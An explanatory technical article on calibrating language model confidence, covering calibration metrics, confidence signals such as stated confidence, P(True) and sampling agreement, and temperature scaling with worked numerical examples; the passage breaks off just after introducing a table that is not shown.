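# Calibrating Language Model Confidence with Per-Model Transformations: Temperature Scaling and Its Variants

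## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

Confidence calibration adjusts the probabilities that a predictive system attaches to its outputs so that they match how often those outputs are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Language models also produce such probabilities. A user can ask for a percentage along with the answer, or a program can read the probability the model assigned to the words it produced. These numbers help people decide whether to check an answer, hand the question to a person, or prefer one model's answer to another's.

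The same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. At 90% confidence, one model may be right 95% of the time and another only 60%. A common remedy leaves the model unchanged and fits a small function that converts its raw confidence into a probability that reflects how often its answers are right. Temperature scaling, the best-known such function, has a single parameter.

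Interest in the problem grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

### Tokens, logits and log-odds

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

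Calibration usually treats an answer as either right or wrong. A probability p has log-odds of log(p / (1 − p)), and statisticians also use the word logit for this quantity. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, 0.99 has 4.6, and 0.1 has −2.2. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns log-odds x back into a probability. Log-odds can be any real number, so a value that has been stretched or shifted still converts to a valid probability. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds moves 0.5 to 0.73, but 0.99 only to 0.996.

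### Calibrated, overconfident, underconfident

Guo and colleagues call confidence perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined over a collection of answers, since a single answer with a confidence of 0.8 may be right or wrong. Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that a classifier can have the highest attainable accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration, for instance by putting all its probability on its first choice every time.

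*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the calibration error at confidence level p as p minus the share of correct answers at that level. A positive error means overconfidence and a negative error means underconfidence. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the error is +0.1 and the model is overconfident at that level. The same model can be underconfident at other levels. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the percentages that language models state, reports a cruder measure called the calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers.

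### Ten answers, measured

Suppose a model answers ten questions with the following results.

| Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 |

Six answers are right and the mean confidence is 0.75, so the model is overconfident by 0.15 overall.

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated. It groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated confidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. With bins 0.2 wide, the ten answers fall into three bins: four answers with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.75, four with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.50, and two with mean confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.50. All three points lie below the diagonal.

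The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here that is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.95 has a penalty of 0.0025, and a wrong one at 0.75 has a penalty of 0.5625. The ten penalties add up to 2.625, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. Log loss uses a logarithmic penalty instead, which is −log p for a right answer with confidence p and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. With natural logarithms, the ten answers average 0.72. Lower is better for all three measures.

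### What the bins hide

Halving the bin width to 0.1 raises the ECE of the same ten answers from 0.15 to 0.31. The wider bins had grouped the two wrong answers at 0.75 confidence with the two right answers at 0.65. Confidence was too high by 0.75 for the first pair and too low by 0.35 for the second, and these errors largely cancelled when averaged together.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the error computed by averaging within bins can be lower than the true calibration error but never higher. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.49. For an image classifier that they had already recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

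Small samples have the opposite effect, making a model look less calibrated than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.7, exactly seven will be right only about 27% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy will be 0.11 by chance alone. The 0.31 above is therefore no more trustworthy than the 0.15, since each of its bins contains only two answers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off between these two kinds of error. In its experiments, the choice of calibration measure drastically changed which recalibration method performed best. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more consistent rankings than bins of equal width, although *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes 15 bins of equal width as the most popular way to measure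 calibration.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no estimator can reliably recover the true calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. The paper's own measure, rankECE, does at least avoid bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The average is zero in expectation for a calibrated model and positive if neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign. Binned ECE is still widely used, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) documents. Two binned ECE figures are comparable only if the bins match and the samples are of similar size.

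### Why the Brier score and log loss favour honest probabilities

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest when, and only when, the reported probability equals the true one.

*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) gives a short proof that the expected Brier score is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the reported confidence. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2p − 2q, which is zero only at p = q, and the second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. If q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a reported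 confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.29 for 0.99.

Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the expected penalty at q = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the best policy would be to report 1 every time. ECE also fails, because a trivial predictor can achieve an ECE of zero.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper rules, but they treat extreme confidences differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99, which has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while log loss grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty, so a few confident errors can dominate log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel add that two proper rules may rank two imperfect forecasters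 in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, so the choice between rules should depend on the intended use.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The ten answers above form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and the two tie in 2, so AUROC is (13 + 2 × 0.5)/24 = 14/24, or about 0.58.

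We can compare that model with two extreme ones that also get six of ten answers right. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The other gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.90 to its wrong ones. The table uses the bins of width 0.2. It also splits the Brier score, as Kumar and colleagues describe, into a part due to miscalibration and a part that would remain after perfect recalibration.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Due to miscalibration | Remainder | Log loss | AUROC |
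|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts that repeat the historical record for the date are likewise calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are not concentrated on particular outcomes. The last model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is badly calibrated because every answer given with 0.90 confidence is wrong. In a more realistic case, a model might assign confidences of 80%, 90% and 97% to questions that it gets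 right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. These confidences rank the questions correctly but are all too high.

A function applied to the confidence can fix only one of these faults. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 would completely correct the last model. No function can do the same for the model with constant confidence, because equal inputs always give equal outputs. More generally, Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that a strictly increasing function keeps the order of the answers and so doesn't change AUROC.

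That limit matters in practice. Grimbly tested seven language models on exam questions in English and in African languages, and let each model skip the African-language questions on which it was least confident until its error rate on the rest was no higher than in English. The models could answer only 7.6% of these questions. Recalibration reduced the ECE but left this share unchanged. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the model's correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature on factual questions, it still discarded about 28%.

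Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticize earlier work on uncertainty about the meaning of answers for measuring mostly discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC because a model's stated percentages may be off in scale but still in a useful order. Good results on both calibration and discrimination can also mislead. In a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question, regardless of the answer given, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

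### The calibration set and the test set

We fit a function from confidence to probability on a calibration set of questions with known answers, then measure how well it works on a separate test set, also with known answers. For the ten answers above, a lookup table could bring ECE to zero by mapping each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level, such as 0.75 to 0 and 0.65 to 1, but we would have no reason to trust it on an eleventh question. In their image experiment, Kumar and colleagues divided 50,000 labelled images into three sets: 20,000 to fit the function, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error.

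The data must be split into calibration and test sets by question rather than by row, because language model experiments often contain many versions of one question, such as rewordings, translations, reordered options, or repeated samples of the model's answer. If five rewordings all draw the same wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9, and three land in the calibration set and two in the test set, the fitting has already accounted for the error that the test is meant to catch. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) warns that question difficulty and answer format can leak between the sets even when the generated texts differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a leak in earlier work on the same model, where a random split of related rows had inflated the results. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards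 for science based on machine learning, includes the equivalent rule for medicine, which is to keep all samples from one patient on the same side of the split.

A function with one parameter can't memorise much about individual questions, so the damage should be greatest for flexible functions with many parameters. Even for simple functions, though, error bars come out too narrow if related rows are treated as independent, because five rewordings of one question carry much less information than five different questions. Grimbly therefore computes intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

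## What confidence signals do language models give?

A calibration function takes a raw confidence score as input, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. A program can ask the model to write a percentage (stated confidence), ask it whether its answer is true and read the probability of the word "True" (P(True)), average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer (sequence probability), or ask the same question several times and count how often the model repeats the answer (agreement). These methods require different kinds of access to the model and different amounts of computation, and they produce very different scores for the same model on the same questions.

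### Stated confidence

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the prompt "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", with a note that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. This method needs only the model's text output, so it works with any model a user can query, and it uses a few extra tokens.

Xiong and colleagues trace the idea to 2022 work by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who fine-tuned a model to state its confidence. In mid-2023 two groups independently tried asking chat models for their confidence without such training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, did so partly because many providers withheld the models' own probabilities. Earlier results also suggested that those probabilities became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),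 which companies use to train chat models to give answers that people prefer. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for a probability estimated by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. The comparison was therefore between stated confidence and agreement among samples, not token probabilities. Their ECE also averages squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their figures are comparable only with each other.

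A model can state its confidence in words instead of numbers. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", then converted each phrase into a probability. They based the probabilities either on a survey of 123 people or on the model's average accuracy for each phrase on a set of calibration questions. The second method is itself a simple calibration function, and it cut the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo from 0.166 to 0.064 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

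Xiong and colleagues found that most of the confidence percentages models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) found the same with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65.1%. The AUROC was 0.548, so the percentages barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, average confidence was lower, at 68.1%, with an accuracy of 50.1% and an AUROC of 0.700.

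### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True). They first let the model answer a question. A second prompt then repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and breaks off where the letter should come. The model doesn't need to write anything at this point, because the program reads the probabilities of the two options directly. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, give the usual formula, which ignores all other tokens:

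P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. Models' own answers were harder for them to judge than answers written by people. Models of every size also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models.

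The same paper reports that a version of the model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, this signal, called P(IK) for "I know", was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

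P(True) requires token probabilities. Without them, a program can ask the true-or-false question repeatedly and count the replies, as Tian and colleagues did, but ten replies allow only eleven possible values. The main drawback of P(True) is the computation needed for a second pass, in which the model rereads the question and the answer, especially if the answer includes pages of reasoning. Ma and colleagues avoided most of this computation by appending the true-or-false question to the original response while the model's computations for it were still in memory. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average, and the ECE was no higher than with the standard method in 10 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

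### Sequence probability and perplexity

If a model writes an answer of n tokens and gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

sequence probability = e^(mean log-probability)

perplexity = e^(−mean log-probability) = 1 / sequence probability

If the mean log-probability is −0.105, the sequence probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is 0.90 and the perplexity is 1.11. The 0.90 measures how expected the wording was and does not mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

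A false answer can be fluent, as in Xiong and colleagues' example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word fits naturally after the ones before it. A true answer can also be improbable, because even a model that is certain of the fact has to divide its probability among many wordings. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model might name the first American president as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president".

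Averaging is meant to remove the effect of length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred, while the geometric mean is 0.9 for both. But averaging can hide a mistake. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.95, even though that one token may be a wrong digit that makes a calculation wrong.

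Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that some confident errors can't be avoided in a large class of language models. The model's task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with most of the common ways of encoding token positions. Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some infinite string and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model fails to copy, although the log of that string's perplexity is at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). If γ is zero, meaning the model is certain of the first string, the log-perplexity of these miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

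The proof relies on continuity. In a long enough input, changing one bit hardly changes the model's output probabilities. The researchers showed this with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one, using a small Transformer trained only to copy and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its reply too early.

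This theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct string, whereas a confidence signal uses the probability of the string the model wrote. The paper also shows that, given the altered input, the model tends to write the original string, with almost the same probability for each bit as before. The wrong answer therefore has nearly the same sequence probability as the right one. The theorem shows only that such inputs exist, not how common they are in ordinary use. Sequence probability is often informative in practice. In the experiments of Hobelsberger and colleagues, a score based on the total log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.838 on GSM8K and 0.841 on TriviaQA, well above stated confidence on both.

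Sequence probability takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the token probabilities as it generates text. However, users can compute it only if the provider releases those probabilities.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A program can also sample M answers to the same question and measure how many match the answer in hand:

agreement = (number of the M samples that match the answer) / M

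Measuring agreement among M sampled answers requires only the model's text output, but it takes M extra runs. The sampling temperature must also be above zero, since otherwise the model would produce nearly the same text each time. The confidence values are multiples of 1/M, so five samples can give only six different levels. Free-form answers also require a way to determine whether two wordings mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues used a second language model for this, and Hobelsberger and colleagues averaged numerical scores for similarity in meaning.

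Agreement is high when a model keeps repeating the same mistake, and it can be low when every answer is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it answers "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. Again 18 of 20 answers are right, but agreement for acetaminophen is only 0.3.

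Xiong and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence. They added up the stated confidences of the matching answers and divided by the total stated confidence of all samples. If the model states the same percentage every time, the score equals agreement. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with five separate samples per question. Average confidence fell from 98.8% to 47.0%, well below the majority answer's accuracy of 78.1%, but the ECE still improved from 0.335 to 0.145.

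### One model, four different numbers

Wang, Ni and colleagues measured all four signals from Llama-3.1-70B on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The table gives the average confidence for two of these four groups of questions.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost | One correct answer (accuracy 48.0%) | Six correct answers (accuracy 61.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 94.8% | 92.3% |
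| P(True) | Token probabilities | A second pass | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Perplexity-based score | Token probabilities | Almost none | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Agreement | Text | Several more answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |

On questions with one correct answer, the same model's average confidence ranges from 51% to 95% depending on the signal, with no change in accuracy. A confidence of 80% would be unusually low for stated confidence and high for agreement, so no single correction could suit both. The average P(True) is also far from the 50% that Kadavath and colleagues saw without worked examples, although the models, questions and prompts all differed.

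On the second group of questions, accuracy was almost 14 percentage points higher, but all four signals were lower, and agreement fell the most. A function fitted to agreement on questions with a single correct answer would therefore produce confidence estimates that are much too low on questions with several correct answers.

### Uncorrected scores on mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues compared token-based signals more systematically, using five open models and three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, a harder version called GSMHard, and SVAMP. The models wrote out their reasoning and then a final answer, so a signal can average over the tokens of the whole response or only those of the final answer. The table shows the ECE before any correction, calculated with ten bins.

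| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic mean | Whole response, geometric mean | Answer only, arithmetic mean | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 |
| | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 |
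| | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.251 |
| | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.315 |
| | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
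| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 |
| | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

The arithmetic mean of token probabilities gave a lower ECE over the whole response than over the answer alone in all 15 rows. The final answer mostly follows from the reasoning before it, so once a model has written a wrong intermediate result, the wrong final number has a high probability. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer-only score equals the error rate to three decimals on all three datasets, so confidence was practically 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The reasoning contains more information. Average token probabilities were similar at the start of right and wrong responses and then drifted apart, with wrong responses slightly lower.

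The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 rows, including all five for GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its greater sensitivity to improbable tokens, which may mark errors. In the earlier example with one token at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.99 and the geometric mean is 0.95. The geometric mean is also never above the arithmetic mean, so it gives lower scores, and that alone reduces the ECE wherever scores are too high. A low ECE before correction can therefore be partly due to scores that happen to be on the right scale, which a calibration function can correct anyway.

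P(True) had a clearly lower ECE than the answer-only score for both Llama models, but a similar ECE for DeepSeek and the Qwen models. Some gaps in the table are within sampling error. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, for example, the 95% intervals for P(True) and the geometric mean overlap. The figures may also overstate DeepSeek's overconfidence. The model had learned to mark its final answers in a format the grading program didn't look for, so the program may have counted some right answers as wrong.

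### How much the wording of the request matters

Small changes to the wording of an instruction have little effect on stated confidence. Xia and colleagues phrased the instruction in ten equivalent ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence of 11 models when the answer stayed the same. On two of their datasets, the standard deviation across phrasings was 1 to 2 percentage points for stated confidence and 5 to 7 points for P(True).

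That steadiness is partly a drawback, because stated confidence also hardly changes when the answer does. When a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question, its stated confidence moved by only about 3 to 7 points beyond its ordinary variation, while P(True) moved by 18 to 25 points.

Changing the structure of the request has much larger effects. Tian and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo for either its best guess or several guesses, with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. They borrowed the idea from psychology research, which found that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence. When they asked for one guess and then for its probability in a second turn, the ECE was 0.340. With a fitted temperature, the ECE was between 0.05 and 0.08 for the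 three single-turn versions, but still 0.203 for the two-turn version. Asking the model to reason step by step did not noticeably improve its stated confidence.

A model's stated confidence depends on how it is requested. In experiments by Wang, Ni and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B stated an average confidence of 94.8% when it gave one answer and a percentage together, 81.9% when it listed several candidates, and 63.6% when a separate query asked about the finished answer. Its accuracy on these questions was 48.0% in all three cases. A function fitted to one format therefore needs to be refitted, or at least retested, if the format changes.

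### Putting the signals on the log-odds scale

Most calibration functions work on log-odds, so a stated confidence of 80% becomes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. For P(True), the log-odds equal log p("True") − log p("False"), which is the difference between the two tokens' logits. The conversion changes only the scale, so a sequence probability converted to log-odds still measures how expected the wording was.

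A model can also state probabilities for several options at once. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked models to spread their confidence over a list of labels, such as 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative" for a film review. They warn against treating these numbers as logits and applying softmax. With two labels, softmax would turn 0.99 into 0.73. With 60 labels, it would turn even a stated probability of 1 into 0.04. On film reviews where stated confidence was too high, this mistake led to a fitted temperature of 0.31, a value that would normally correct underconfidence.

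The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability before applying the softmax. These logarithms may differ from the original logits by an unknown constant, but the constant cancels in the softmax. The softmax also makes the probabilities sum to 1, which is useful because some models state probabilities that don't.

Stated confidences of 0% and 100% are also difficult to calibrate because their log-odds are minus and plus infinity. The usual solution is to clip them, replacing 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. The choice of ε can matter a great deal if a model often says 100%. For example, a calibration temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so a stated confidence of 100% becomes about 91% if ε is 0.01 and about 99% if ε is 0.0001.

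| 100% clipped to | Log-odds | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.999 |

A reasonable clipping value depends on how finely the model reports its confidence. If it uses whole percentages, 100% covers everything from 99.5% upwards, which suggests clipping at 0.995. If it uses only multiples of 5, 0.975 is more appropriate. Researchers have to fix the value before they look at the test results. For agreement between samples, a standard alternative to clipping is to add one half to both the matching and non-matching counts. Ten matches out of ten then give log(10.5/0.5) = 3.0, while five out of five give 2.4, which reflects the smaller sample.

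Some scores have no upper limit, such as the negative log-probability of a whole answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues converted this score into a confidence between 0 and 1 by capping it at its 98th percentile over the evaluation set, rescaling it so that the lowest value became 0 and the cap became 1, and subtracting the result from 1. An answer's confidence therefore depends on which other questions are in the set, and a confidence of 1 means only that no other answer in the set had a lower score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average confidence was 58.7% and the accuracy was 79.0%, but that gap reflects the rescaling as much as the model.

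Platt scaling makes this step unnecessary. It multiplies the score by a slope, adds a constant and treats the result as log-odds. The slope and constant come from the calibration set, so the confidence for a new answer depends only on that answer's own score.

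## How does temperature scaling work?

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a positive number T, the calibration temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For K options with logits z₁ to z_K,

scaled probability of option i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Raising T makes them more even, and each one approaches 1/K as T grows. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example give the following results.

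| T | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the model's first choice and its accuracy stay the same.

### Working from probabilities

Many providers release probabilities but not logits. Probabilities are enough, because raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result:

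scaled probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

To see why, let S be the sum of e^z over all options, so that pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/S. Then pᵢ^(1/T) = e^(zᵢ/T)/S^(1/T). The factor S^(1/T) is the same for every option, so it cancels when we divide each result by their sum. For T = 2, the square roots of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row of the table. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the two forms always agree, so temperature scaling can be applied to the probabilities when the logits are hidden.

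A probability rounded to zero has to be replaced, just like a stated confidence of 0%. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes adding a tiny constant. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how the replacement value changes the fitted temperature. They tested Laya, a small model that chooses among options supplied by the user, on synthetic questions. Its probabilities were rounded to four decimals, and on 99% of the questions with 12 options, at least one option had a probability of exactly zero. Replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁹ gave a fitted temperature of 4.20, 10⁻⁶ gave 2.84, and half the rounding step gave 2.25. The correction still worked, with almost the same calibration error afterward in each case, but the fitted temperature depended partly on the replacement value.

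If a system has already applied a temperature to its logits, a temperature fitted to its published probabilities multiplies the earlier one. Laya's software had divided the logits for these questions by 0.5, so the fitted temperature of 4.20 corresponds to a temperature of 2.10 on the original logits.

### The form for right and wrong answers

A stated confidence is a single number c, with no probabilities for the alternatives. We can treat it as a distribution over two outcomes, right with probability c and wrong with probability 1 − c. The formula then becomes

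scaled confidence = σ(logit(c)/T)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Dividing the log-odds by T is the same as raising the odds, c/(1 − c), to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.8 has its odds reduced from 4 to 2 and becomes 0.67. A confidence of 0.5 never changes, and confidences on either side of it move towards it when T is above 1.

With more than two options, the two-outcome form and the softmax form give different results. In the table above, the softmax form with T = 2 lowers the first option from 0.665 to 0.506. The two-outcome form uses only the 0.665 and gives 0.585. Because the softmax form also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, two questions with the same top probability can end up with different confidences. On Laya's 12-option questions, the median top probability was 0.999 before scaling, and the middle 80% of top probabilities ranged from 0.41 to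 0.93 afterwards. A temperature fitted with one form should therefore not be used with the other.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on 100 calibration questions and gets 75 right. A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9, and an accuracy of 0.75 has odds of 3. We need 9^(1/T) = 3, so T = log 9 / log 3 = 2.

The same temperature then applies to every other confidence from this model, so 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. The 100 questions give no direct evidence about those levels, so this step assumes that the model's log-odds are too large by the same factor at every confidence level.

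Real calibration sets contain many confidence levels, and each may need a different temperature. Suppose the model also gives a confidence of 0.99 on another 100 questions and gets 95 right. This group alone would need T = 1.56. The usual way to choose one temperature for both groups is to minimize log loss on the calibration set.

### Fitting by log loss

For the first 100 questions, log loss gives the same answer as the calculation by hand. The table also shows the expected log loss, the average loss we would see if the scaled confidence were exactly right.

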